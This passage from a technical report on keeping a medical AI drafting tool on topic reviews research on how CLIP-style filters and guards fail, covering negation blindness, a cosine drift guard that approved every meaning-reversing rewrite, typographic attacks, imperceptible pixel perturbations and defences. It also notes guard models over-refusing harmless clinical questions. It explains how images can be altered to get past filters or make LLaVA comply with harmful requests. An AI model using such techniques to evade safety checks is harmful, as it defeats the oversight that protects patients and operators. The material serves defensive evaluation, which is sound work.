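CLIP has the same difficulty when it compares a description with an image. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it on everyday photographs. For the phrase "a X", where X is a type of object, CLIP scored photographs containing the object higher than those without it in 88% of pairs. For "no X", it should have scored the photographs without the object higher, but it did so in only 11% of pairs. Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to handle negation or word combinations did so in between 9% and 19% of pairs.

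To find the cause, Alshehri and colleagues split the vector t of a phrase about two objects, such as "neither A nor B", into the vectors of "a A" and "a B" and a remainder r. For an image vector v, with all vectors scaled to length 1 before the split, the score is

v · t = α (v · t_A) + β (v · t_B) + v · r

The weights α and β were almost equal, so the first two terms in effect average the evidence for A and the evidence for B. The words "and", "or" and "neither" can affect the ranking only through r, which usually contributes too little. Amplifying r raised the result for "no X", where r points in the right direction, from about 12% to 66%. It did not help for "neither A nor B", where r points the wrong way.

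A simple remedy is to remove negation from the text. Alshehri and colleagues computed a score p for the presence of the object and used 1 − p as the score for its absence, which ordered the photographs correctly in 89% of pairs. A filter with negative descriptions already does something similar, because it stores "a knee X-ray" as something to avoid instead of "an X-ray that is not of a knee".

Encoders trained on medical data also struggle with negation. *NAST* (Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti, 2026) tested seven medical encoders, including BiomedCLIP and UniMedCLIP, on multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. All seven did worse when the questions used negated findings, such as "no cardiomegaly", than when the same questions used affirmative equivalents, such as "normal heart size". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) used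 a simpler test, which compared choosing between two findings with choosing between a finding and its negation. Accuracy was lower with negation, by 15.8% for BiomedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH, another medical encoder. On everyday photographs, larger encoders did no better than small ones.

Retraining helps to some extent. Abbasi and colleagues retrained the general-purpose CLIP, mainly in the layers that process negation, and its accuracy gap between affirmative and negated wording shrank from 15.4 to 2.8 percentage points. On a harder test, where the encoder had to pick the one true statement from a set of typically five to seven, accuracy rose from 25% to 56%. The retrained encoder was still wrong almost half the time on this test, which is too often to enforce a rule.

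### The audit of cosine cutoffs

Some software uses a cosine cutoff to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. A "drift guard", for example, compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity is too low. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports an August 2026 audit of such checks. Frias examined 11 pieces of code that appeared to contain one, and nine did, with cutoffs from 0.30 to 0.95.

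Changes in meaning and wording are normally inversely related, so a test has to vary them separately. Frias did this with a two-by-two design. Each invented example below is a variant of "Do not leave out the nodule", with its Jaccard overlap in brackets.

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Do not omit the nodule (0.57) | Be sure to mention the nodule (0.20) |
| Opposite meaning | Leave out the nodule (0.67) | Write nothing about the nodule (0.22) |

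Comparing the two rows within a column shows whether the cosine responds to meaning when the amount of shared wording is about equal, and comparing the columns within a row shows how it responds to wording. The audit had two tasks, one about whether two hypotheses are distinct and one about whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task had ten original sentences with four variants each, for 80 pairs in all. Frias ran them through nine encoder configurations built from seven models.

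All nine configurations separated close wording from distant wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.975 and 1.000. Their AUROCs for distinguishing meaning ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The configuration that the audited drift guard used scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, about the same as guessing.

Without the balanced design, the encoders would have looked far worse. People tend to keep an instruction's words when they reverse it and replace them when they restate it. In Frias's material, the natural reversals had an average word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and the full restatements about 0.06. Comparing only these two groups gave an AUROC of 0.000 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, and at most 0.040 in the rest. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words, the two best encoders reached AUROCs between 0.79 and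 0.90, so embeddings do contain some information about negation.

A fixed cutoff uses that information poorly because wording also affects the cosine. The best cutoff for closely worded pairs differed from the best one for distantly worded pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26, and the software applies its cutoff without identifying which kind of pair it has. Frias tried five cutoffs taken from existing software and vendors' recommendations. He measured balanced accuracy, the average of a check's accuracy on same-meaning pairs and its accuracy on opposite-meaning pairs, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 90 combinations of encoder, cutoff and task, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700, and the median was 0.525.

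### The guard that approved everything

The one deployed drift guard in the audit raises an alarm when the cosine similarity between the original instruction and its rewrite falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the meaning of the original, and it caught none. One rewrite, which scored 0.9608, changed an instruction to withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness into an instruction to administer the drug to those participants.

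The guard also flagged none of the 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved everything it received. This was partly because the cutoff was too low, since the lowest score among the 56 was 0.832. But a higher cutoff would not have fixed the guard, because balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58 even when Frias chose the cutoff using the test answers.

At least one other kind of rewrite was harder to detect than negation. The table gives AUROCs for telling broken rewrites from faithful ones, on the guard's original test set and on a set written in a separate session. An AUROC below 0.5 means that broken rewrites tend to score closer to the original than faithful ones do.

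| Change | Original set | Separate set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Frias then tried to repair the guard. The most promising repair fed the cosine and the Jaccard overlap into a small classifier to account for shared wording. It scored 0.750 on the original set but only 0.533 on the separate one, although he had predicted that it would pass. Faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50 in the original set and between 0.06 and 0.79 in the separate one, so a correction that suited the first set did not suit the second. Switching to one of the two best encoders gave 0.485 and 0.433. A cross-encoder, which processes both texts together, also dropped to 0.533 on the separate set.

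This is a small study by one author, with only ten pairs per cell, so even the best AUROC, 0.90, has a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00. One language model generated the texts, which are mostly short instructions about software or clinical work, and one annotator labelled them. The separate set came from a session that had no access to the earlier material, but not from an independent person. The audit included no images. The 0 out of 56 result therefore describes one badly calibrated guard, and other guards may well catch something. The effect of wording on the cosine is better supported, because it appeared in all nine configurations and fits the earlier findings on negation.

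### What carries over to a topic filter

A topic filter and a drift guard do different jobs. "Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" have the same subject, so a filter for questions about clinical trials should give both a high score. The 56 missed changes would therefore not be errors for a topic filter. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) makes the same distinction between finding texts that are relevant to each other and finding texts that express the same proposition. Only the second task requires sensitivity to negation, to who does what to whom, and to which noun an adjective modifies.

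The two jobs may even conflict. That paper's title indicates that training an encoder for such distinctions made it generalise less well in ordinary search. However, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports comparable performance on general benchmarks after retraining for negation. Until someone tests such retraining on topic filters, an operator has little reason to retrain a working encoder when a separate check could handle permission.

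The danger of using similarity to decide whether a request is allowed does carry over. Suppose a hospital stores the forbidden request "How can I use this scan to make a false claim?" and blocks anything very similar. A fraud investigator who asks "How can I tell if someone used this scan to make a false claim?" may be blocked, while a fraudster who describes the plan in other words may get through. Frias's failed repair is also a reason to have someone outside the team write some of the test requests, since a filter can do well on requests its developers wrote and fail on other people's.

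A filter could still use embeddings to judge whether a request is allowed, provided it learns from examples of allowed requests. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues built for image prompts, described earlier, learned from harmful and harmless prompts. *Trust The Typical* (2026) instead measures how far a prompt lies from known safe ones. Its test of wrongful refusals used 3,500 safe training prompts, all of a kind that language models sometimes refuse by mistake. Both systems need labelled requests, which a list of topic descriptions does not supply.

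### Teaching refusal through examples in the prompt

The operator can also try to make the generative model itself refuse. Xue and colleagues tested a method that doesn't require retraining. The prompt includes several harmful medical questions, each followed by a refusal, before the user's question for the model to imitate. WizardLM-13B, a language model without safety training, wrote the harmful questions.

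The test ran two versions of LLaVA-Med on 660 medical images, including CT, MRI and X-ray, with harmful and harmless clinical questions for each. The paper's abstract gives the number of imaging modalities as nine, but the main text lists seven. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that each version answered and the percentage of harmless ones that it refused.

| Refusal examples | v1: harmful answered | v1: harmless refused | v1.5: harmful answered | v1.5: harmless refused |
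|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 2.1 | 61.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 30.6 | 44.8 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 42.6 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 21.3 | 12.8 | 45.1 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 32.6 | 6.3 | 47.3 | 4.7 |

With two examples, version 1 answered far fewer harmful questions (17.9%) but refused almost a third of the harmless ones. Its refusals were still somewhat selective. Reaching the same 17.9% by refusing at random would have meant refusing about 76% of the harmless questions.

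Xue and colleagues emphasise that adding examples makes the model refuse fewer harmless questions. But the table shows that the share of harmful questions answered also rose, from 13% with 4 examples to 33% with 16. Version 1.5 kept answering most harmless questions throughout, but it also answered more than 40% of the harmful ones.

When there is room for only a few examples, the researchers recommend mixing refusals with harmless questions that receive an answer. The model refused the most questions, both harmful and harmless, when the refusals came last. When they came first, it answered harmful questions nearly as often as it did with no examples. Random order produced results in between. This suggests that the model partly copies whatever it saw most recently, which makes examples an unreliable way to enforce a rule about fraud.

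The rates are approximate because the scoring used keywords such as "sorry" and "illegal" to identify refusals. An answer that explained a fraud and added that it was illegal would count as a refusal, and an evasive answer without any of the keywords would count as help. The questions were also short and clear, unlike many real questions.

Refusing harmless medical questions is less of a problem in recent general-purpose models. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o declined 0.44% of ordinary open-ended benchmark questions, GPT-5.4 declined 0.06%, and Gemini-3-Flash declined none. Borderline questions are harder. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that models which refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless borderline ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no such relationship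 among 72 models that received instructions for a care robot. The trade-off therefore depends on the models and the requests, so an operator has to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests and accepts harmful ones on the deployment's own questions.

### Which checks must follow

The request needs a separate permission check after the topic filter. One option is a guard model, a language model trained to recognise harmful prompts. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) tested several on 1,100 harmful requests in realistic medical language and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. Llama-Guard-3-1B blocked 98.6% of the harmful requests and 7.4% of the harmless questions. OpenAI's moderation model blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions but missed more than half of the harmful requests. Llama Guard wrongly blocked some questions about palliative care, intensive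 care and toxicology, where clinicians routinely discuss dangerous drugs. If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests such a guard blocks will be harmless, for the same reason as with off-topic uploads.

How much a guard adds depends on the model behind it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the harmful requests on its own and to 0.1% behind Llama Guard. But its score for safe helpfulness, which rewards directing the user to something safe, fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because a blocked user receives no advice. A medically trained relative of this model, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of the requests, so a guard could prevent far more of them. An operator cannot assume that a medical model still refuses what the general model it came from would refuse.

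Quantities and fixed obligations need exact rules. If a drafting tool must not change a measurement or dose, ordinary code can compare the number in the draft with the number in the source and reject "50 mg" where the source has "5 mg", however similar the two sentences are.

A request to leave a nodule out of a report may contain none of the words that a guard model associates with harm, so the finished report also needs to be checked against the image, as with the misread knee X-ray.

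Some permissions depend on who is asking. A fraud investigator and a fraudster could submit the same scan and ask, in the same words, how it might support a false claim. The tool can distinguish them only by the user's account and its access rights.

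## Images altered to deceive the encoder

In the earlier tests, photographs outranked chest X-rays by accident. A user can also deliberately alter an off-topic image by adding words to it or by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Both changes raise the image's score, so a stricter threshold makes deception harder but doesn't rule it out.

### Words inside the picture

Pictures on the web often contain words that also appear in their captions, such as those in shop signs and book titles. Recognising these words helps the encoder match pictures with captions, so it learns to do so during contrastive training. As a side effect, a written word can affect the embedding more than the object next to it. A photo of a clock with a note reading "taxi" may get an embedding closer to "taxi" than to "clock". Researchers call this a typographic attack.

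*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 1,162 photographs. Nine people photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word written on it. The researchers also made two copies of each photograph, one with the word covered and one with it in printed type. Each encoder had to choose between the object's name and the written word, so guessing would be right half the time.

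Across 99 encoders, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and printed words by 36. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the encoders and for four generative models, which answered the same question in multiple-choice form.

| Model | Word covered up | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, large, 336-pixel input | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B, small | 98.5 | 74.7 |
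| SigLIP | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA-Llama3, 8B | 98.1 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

The size of the encoder made no clear difference, but its training data did. Encoders of one design ranged from 68% to 92% depending on their training data. One large web collection gave 89% unfiltered, but only 71% after its developers used OpenAI's CLIP to select the pairs with high cosine similarity. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that this kind of selection passes the filtering model's weakness on to encoders trained on the selected data.

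A filter with one permitted description d, one negative description n and a threshold of 0.5 makes the same choice as this test, since the permitted share is at least 0.5 exactly when cos(v, d) ≥ cos(v, n). If OpenAI's encoder reacted to a dog beside the words "chest X-ray" as it did to the objects in the test, this filter would accept about two thirds of such pictures. With maximum cosine, the words only have to lift the score to the threshold, even if the picture still matches "a dog" better.

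Someone can also submit an image containing the permitted phrase without intending to deceive the filter. For example, a scanned referral letter that requests a chest X-ray might pass solely because it contains that phrase.

### The attention heads that carry text

CLIP's usual image encoder is a transformer. It computes a vector for each region, or patch, of the image, plus one called the class token, which collects information from the patches and becomes the image's embedding. Each layer has a dozen or more attention heads that collect this information, and each head assigns a weight to every patch.

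Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for where written words enter the class token. After every layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the class token, one to name the object in the image and the other to name a word they had added to it. Accuracy on the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy on the word stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose sharply and exceeded 99% at the last layer.

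They then scored each head by the share of its attention that falls on text. If A_p(x) is the weight that a head gives to patch p of image x, the score is

T = Σ_x [ Σ_{p in text} A_p(x) / Σ_p A_p(x) ]

The words filled the bottom two rows of patches in each of 10,000 photographs. With 14 rows per image, a head that spread its attention evenly would give those two rows a seventh of it. A few heads gave them far more, all in the second half of the network, just before the sharp rise in accuracy.

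*Dyslexify* switches such heads off by setting their contribution to the class token to zero, so the encoder needs no retraining. Hufe and colleagues went through the heads from the highest score down. They selected a head only if switching it off improved accuracy on images with added words, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. They selected 8 of 144 heads in the smallest encoder and 26 of 576 in the largest.

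A further experiment supports the explanation. Moving the selected heads' attention away from the patches reduced the added words' influence on the result, and moving it towards the patches increased that influence. The treated encoders also became worse at recognising words, by 8 to 30 percentage points in a separate test. This loss is acceptable in a topic filter, which does not have to recognise words.

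### Clean and attacked accuracy with added text

To select heads, *Dyslexify* needs images with class labels. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found a way to do it without them. They broke each head's output down into features and collected the images that activate each feature. If the images all show Siamese cats, their embeddings lie close together. If they share only a printed word, the embeddings are scattered. The clarity score of a feature c is the average cosine over all pairs of its N images:

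CS(c) = 1/(N(N − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} cos(v_i, v_j)

A head whose features have unusually low clarity for its layer probably carries information about text. The method redirects that head's attention from the patches to the class token. An alternative score measures how much the patches containing words contribute to each feature. It requires images with words added at known positions and a small sample for choosing a cutoff.

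An adaptive version suppresses a selected head only when the head's output is unusually strong compared with its output on ordinary, text-free images. It therefore works partly as a text detector and does not affect how most ordinary images are processed. However, the researchers tuned its sensitivity on attacked images, so this version requires labels.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five encoders. Defense-Prefix is an older method that learns an extra word to place in the text descriptions. The last four columns show results on collections of images with misleading words, and the first three of these collections are photographs of real notes.

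| Defence | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity score, adaptive | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |

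All the defences recover much of the lost accuracy and, on average, only slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary images. In the largest encoder, however, accuracy on ordinary images fell by as much as 2.9 percentage points, a loss that the adaptive version reduced to 0.4.

A much simpler method finds the words with text-recognition software and blurs them. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with it, but Hufe and colleagues tested it on photographs with added words, and it beat *Dyslexify* on all five encoders. On one of the larger encoders, accuracy was 46.7% without a defence, 68.8% with *Dyslexify* and 79.6% with blurring. Blurring changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.3 percentage points. However, it adds a step for every image, whereas an operator has to switch off the heads only once.

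The attacks behind these figures were not tailored to the defences, since the misleading words came from fixed collections or were placed at random. Hufe and colleagues argue that they could not test an attacker who knows about the defences, because written words cannot be optimised the way pixels can. But such an attacker could still use trial and error, which doesn't require that kind of optimisation. The results are therefore good evidence about accidental text and careless attackers, but weaker evidence about persistent attackers.

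### Text on medical images

A filter for medical images can't reject every image that contains text, because the text is often legitimate. A radiograph usually carries a letter, "L" or "R", to mark the patient's side, and may also carry a date or a note on the patient's position.

Hufe and colleagues tested WhyLesionCLIP, an encoder for skin lesions, by adding misleading diagnostic labels to the images. The table gives its diagnostic accuracy in percent, without and with the *Dyslexify* defence.

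| Collection | Clean | Text added | Clean, defended | Text added, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | 77.8 | 55.2 | 77.5 | 70.9 |
| Melanoma | 84.1 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 81.4 |
| BCN20k | 32.0 | 19.7 | 32.5 | 26.5 |
| HAM10k | 35.7 | 19.5 | 40.2 | 24.4 |

On ISIC 2019, the encoder only had to choose between benign and malignant, so the words added to the images reduced its accuracy almost to chance. The researchers also used this collection to select the heads, so the other three collections are a fairer test of the defence. The defence recovered most of the lost accuracy on the Melanoma images but only about a third on HAM10k.

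The evidence on X-rays is less clear. The same researchers examined WhyXrayCLIP, a related encoder for chest X-rays, but reported only how easily a classifier can recover added words from its embeddings. According to the paper's text, this is easier than with the skin encoder, perhaps because the X-ray encoder learned to recognise letters from the side markers in its training images. According to the headings of the accompanying figure, it is harder, and the markers may have made the encoder more robust. The researchers did not report how often added words change a diagnosis or get a knee X-ray past a filter for chest X-rays.

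Side markers also complicate the defences. The adaptive version learns what is normal from text-free photographs, so it might treat the letter on every X-ray as an attack. An operator would have to calibrate it on the hospital's own X-rays. The operator can safely blur the copy that the filter checks, but the drafting model may need the marker to tell left from right. If the operator blurs only the filter's copy, any misleading words still reach the drafting model.

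### Pixel changes too small to notice

Changing pixels slightly can have a stronger effect than adding words, and it leaves no visible sign. Let φ(x) be the embedding of an off-topic image x, d the embedding of a permitted description and t the threshold. An attacker can deceive the filter if there is another image z such that

|z_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and cos(φ(z), d) ≥ t

The number ε limits how much each pixel value may change. Brightness usually has 255 steps between black and white, so ε = 4/255 allows a change of up to four steps. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and changes of 4/255 as noticeable to a user who pays close attention.

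Such an image z is hard to exclude because many tiny changes add up. Let g_i be the rate at which the score rises with pixel value i. For small changes, the score can rise by about

ε Σ_i |g_i|

An encoder can be easy to mislead even if it is insensitive to each pixel. A common input size for CLIP is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. Suppose the filter's threshold is 0.30 and a photo of a dog scores 0.15. At ε = 4/255, an average |g_i| of about 0.00006 is enough to raise the score to the threshold. At that average, taking a single value all the way from black to white would change the score by only 0.00006, but shifting every value by 4/255 in the right direction would change it by 0.15. This estimate treats the score as a straight line over this small range, which is only roughly true.

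A filter is easier to deceive if its encoder is fixed and public. Anyone can download such an encoder, including the one in the Stable Diffusion filter, and calculate on their own computer how each pixel affects the score. The operator sees none of their failed attempts. The permitted descriptions are easy to guess, and the score is a simple formula with no hidden part. Failed attacks don't prove that a filter is safe, because a different attack might still find an image that deceives it.

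The original CLIP has almost no resistance to altered images. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked it on ImageNet and 13 other image datasets. Its average accuracy on those 13 fell from 73% to 0%, even when each pixel value could change by at most 2/255 of its range. These attacks only had to cause a misclassification, but an attack can also move an image's embedding towards that of a chosen text.

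Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, studied such attacks on ImageBind, an encoder that places images, text and other kinds of data in one space. Unaltered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 with an unrelated text chosen by the attacker. After alterations that the paper calls imperceptible, the average was 0.72. A filter whose genuine matches score around 0.3 could treat 0.72 as suspicious, but this would stop only attackers whose images score well above genuine matches.

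### Why attacks carry over

An attacker may not need access to the exact system. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to mislead OpenFlamingo, then gave them to LLaVA, which has a different language model but the same CLIP encoder. They scored the resulting captions on how closely they matched captions written by people. LLaVA scored 115.5 on ordinary images, 25.5 on images made for OpenFlamingo and 3.1 on images made for LLaVA itself. Images made for LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. The alterations changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its full range.

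These two models share an encoder, so the result does not show that attacks carry over between different encoders. Akbarian and colleagues, citing earlier work, state that such attacks do carry over. One plausible reason is that many encoders are trained on similar images and captions with similar losses, and so respond to similar patterns. Keeping the choice of encoder secret would therefore give an operator only limited protection.

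Images altered to deceive one encoder do not always deceive another. When LLaVA used a version of CLIP further trained to be more robust, images altered for the original CLIP caused no apparent harm. An attack designed specifically for the more robust encoder would test it more fairly.

### Training the encoder on altered images

Adversarial fine-tuning continues an encoder's training on images altered to mislead it. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the encoder to match each altered image with its correct ImageNet class. Schlarmann and colleagues found that this can distort the embeddings of subjects outside ImageNet. Their alternative, FARE, needs no labels. It trains the new encoder φ to give an altered image the embedding that the original encoder φ₀ gave the unaltered one. The loss for an image x uses the worst alteration that training can find within ε:

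L(φ, x) = max_z ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², with |z_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i

Because FARE keeps embeddings near their old positions, the old text descriptions remain usable. The paper proves that an image's cosine with any text changes by at most

2 ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

If the original vector has length 10 and the new one is 0.1 away from it, the cosine can change by up to 0.02. That may be more than the margin between chest and knee X-rays, so the operator should still set the threshold again.

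The table gives average accuracy in percent on the 13 collections other than ImageNet. The number after each method's name is the size of the image changes used to train it, in steps out of 255. The attacker had full access to each defended encoder and used two attacks from a standard suite.

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
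| TeCoA-2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE-2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA-4 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE-4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE-4 did best under attack at both strengths, but it was wrong about two thirds of the time at 4/255, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 12 percentage points. The loss was far greater on satellite images, where small differences matter as they do in X-rays. Accuracy fell from 63% to 18% with FARE-4 and to between 22% and 26% with the other three. The fine-tuning used ImageNet photographs, so an operator should not assume that a robust encoder still separates chest X-rays from knee X-rays.

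The only medical collection among the 13 contains images of tissue. It is uninformative here because the original CLIP scored 52% on a choice between two classes, which left little accuracy above chance to preserve or lose.

Robust encoders did much better against attackers who wanted one particular result. Schlarmann and colleagues made LLaVA write a sentence of their choice in all 150 attempts with the original CLIP, even at 2/255. They never succeeded with TeCoA-4 or FARE-4 at either strength, despite again having full access. With the encoders trained on smaller changes, they succeeded in 2% to 3% of attempts at 4/255. These attacks ran for a long time, and much shorter ones succeeded far less often, so testing a defence only with short attacks will make it look more robust than it is.

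To deceive a filter, an attacker has to raise one score past a threshold. This is probably harder than causing just any mistake, but easier than making a model produce an exact sentence. None of these figures is a direct estimate of how often such an attack would succeed.

### Correcting the image on arrival

Other defences leave the encoder alone and change the image before the filter scores it. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, base theirs on an unexpected property of altered images. When they added a little random noise n to an image, they measured how far its embedding moved, relative to its length:

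τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

The embeddings of altered images moved less than those of ordinary ones, which Xing and colleagues call false stability, so a low τ is a warning sign. If τ is high enough, their defence leaves the image almost unchanged. Otherwise, it alters the image again, within 4/255, to push the embedding as far as possible from where it was. This aims to move the image out of the region where the attacker put it.

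They report consistent gains on 16 image collections without noticeable harm to ordinary images. The attacks they considered try to make CLIP misclassify an image, not to move its embedding towards that of a chosen text. They also point out that attacks designed against a particular defence have defeated earlier methods of this type.

A hospital would also have to recalibrate this defence, because the researchers chose the cutoff for τ on ordinary images from their collections. Chest X-rays lie very close together in CLIP's space, so noise may move them less than it moves photographs. The defence might then mistake valid X-rays for altered ones and push them away from the permitted topic.

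### Regenerating the image and taking a vote

Akbarian and colleagues pass the image through a generative model, which rebuilds it from a compressed description. This tends to remove tiny, unnatural changes. Their preferred version uses a variational autoencoder, whose randomness lets it produce ten slightly different copies. The system classifies each copy and takes the most common answer.

To test the defence, the researchers gave ImageBind's embedding to BindDiffusion, which generates a new picture from it, and used a separate classifier to identify the new picture's subject. The table compares the full method with simpler ones. The accuracy columns show the percentage of pictures in which the classifier identified the original subject. The attacker did not know about any of these defences.

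| Treatment | Cosine with the attacker's text | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 42 | 0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.12 | 37 | 25 |
| Random shift and distortion | 0.12 | 36 | 32 |
| Autoencoder, one copy | 0.12 | 43 | 22 |
| Autoencoder, ten copies and a vote | 0.12 | 46 | 43 |

The classifier named the attacker's subject in 62% of cases without a defence and in none with the full method. Voting across copies raised accuracy in recovering the original subject from 22% with one copy to 43% with ten.

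The vote adds much less for a filter, because the filter's decision depends on the cosine in the second column. JPEG compression, which most image software can do, lowered that cosine as much as the autoencoder did. The regeneration also took 0.3 seconds. That is short compared with the 18 seconds the whole image-generating pipeline needed, but long for a filter that otherwise takes a few hundredths of a second per image.

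In a further test, the attacker knew the autoencoder and took it into account. An attack counted as successful if the cosine similarity with the chosen text reached 0.8. Attacks generally reached this level without the defence, but with it none did, and most ended below 0.19.

An attack that reaches a cosine of only 0.19 has failed by that standard, but its score is still about twice the 0.09 of an unaltered image. The defence leaves little margin if a filter accepts images from about 0.2, as some of the thresholds described earlier would. The paper attributes part of the effect to the autoencoder disrupting the calculations the attack uses to improve the image. An attacker who avoids those calculations might get further, so a test by independent researchers would be more convincing than one by the defence's own developers.

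### When the filter and the generator share an encoder

If the generator shares the filter's encoder, a single alteration can defeat both, just as a single accidental error can. In the BindDiffusion test, for example, the generator worked from the same embedding that the attacker had changed. In the hospital's case, a photo of a dog that the filter misclassifies as a chest X-ray could also be processed as one by the drafting model, which would then write a report on it.

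Failure may not spread in this way. A filter normally uses only the class token or a similar summary, while LLaVA also uses the vectors of individual patches. An attack on the summary may leave the patch vectors fairly accurate. The same difference can weaken a defence, as Hufe and colleagues acknowledge. *Dyslexify* keeps written words out of the class token, but the words remain in the patch vectors, where a generative model can still pick them up.

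A single repair to a shared encoder can protect both components that use it. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with FARE-4 without retraining the rest of the model. LLaVA's average score on captioning and question answering rose from 1.0 to 26.3 under attack at 4/255, but fell from 76.2 to 65.0 on ordinary images. The encoder is only partly responsible for errors caused by words written in images. Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear gain when they gave LLaVA an encoder that had resisted such words better in their tests, whereas models with larger language models generally resisted them better.

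Even a filter that nobody could deceive would correctly admit an altered chest X-ray, because the image is still a chest X-ray, but the alteration may be aimed at the generator. The 150 successful attempts to make LLaVA write a chosen sentence all started from ordinary pictures, and their subjects did not have to change. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With changes of up to 16/255, LLaVA produced harmful output for 24 of 40 requests using the original encoder and 15 using FARE-4. With an unaltered image and the original encoder, it did so for 12. They consider this test preliminary and warn that it may overstate the protection FARE-4 provides.

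### When they differ

Using different encoders reduces the risk that one alteration deceives both. In Akbarian and colleagues' test, the separate classifier still classified 77% of the altered images correctly when given them directly, compared with 85% of the originals, even though ImageBind's embeddings of the altered images had moved almost completely to that of the attacker's text. An operator could therefore refuse an image when two unrelated models assign it to different topics. This check would miss attacks that deceive both models, and it would wrongly refuse some additional images.

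The disadvantage of using separate encoders for the filter and the generator is that the filter's decision applies only to its own encoder's embedding. The filter's encoder may place an image near "a chest X-ray" while the generator's encoder places it far from there. Acceptance is evidence about the image only to the extent that the two encoders agree, so an attacker looks for images on which they disagree.

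Differences in image preparation have a similar effect, even when the encoder is the same. CLIP's standard preparation shrinks an image until its shorter side is 224 pixels long, then keeps only the central square. In an image of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, this cuts off a third of the width and shrinks letters 30 pixels high to about three pixels, which is too small to read. A generator that takes the whole image at a higher resolution receives both the edges and the letters. The filter may also work on an ordinary picture file while the generator uses the original scan, which has a different range of brightness. This difference changed many decisions in Gill and colleagues' test.

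The operator can remove some of these differences by making the filter's and the generator's copies from the same file, with the same crop and brightness conversion. Giving the generator the filter's small copy would remove the rest, but a drafting model needs a larger image to find small nodules. Detail that is only in the larger copy therefore reaches the generator without being checked by the filter.

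## Other ways to keep a model within its domain

An embedding filter accepts or rejects an input based on one vector, which the generative model may never use. Other methods learn from examples of what to refuse, monitor the generative model's activity, try to reconstruct the image, or check the file and its origin. These methods require different things from the operator and have different weaknesses.

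### Classifiers trained on written examples

A classifier for off-topic prompts has to learn from examples, but a tool that hasn't launched has no users to supply them. Chua and colleagues generated the examples with GPT-4o. It wrote system prompts, the instructions that define a chatbot's job, and user prompts for each one, half on topic and half off topic. This produced more than two million pairs of system and user prompts.

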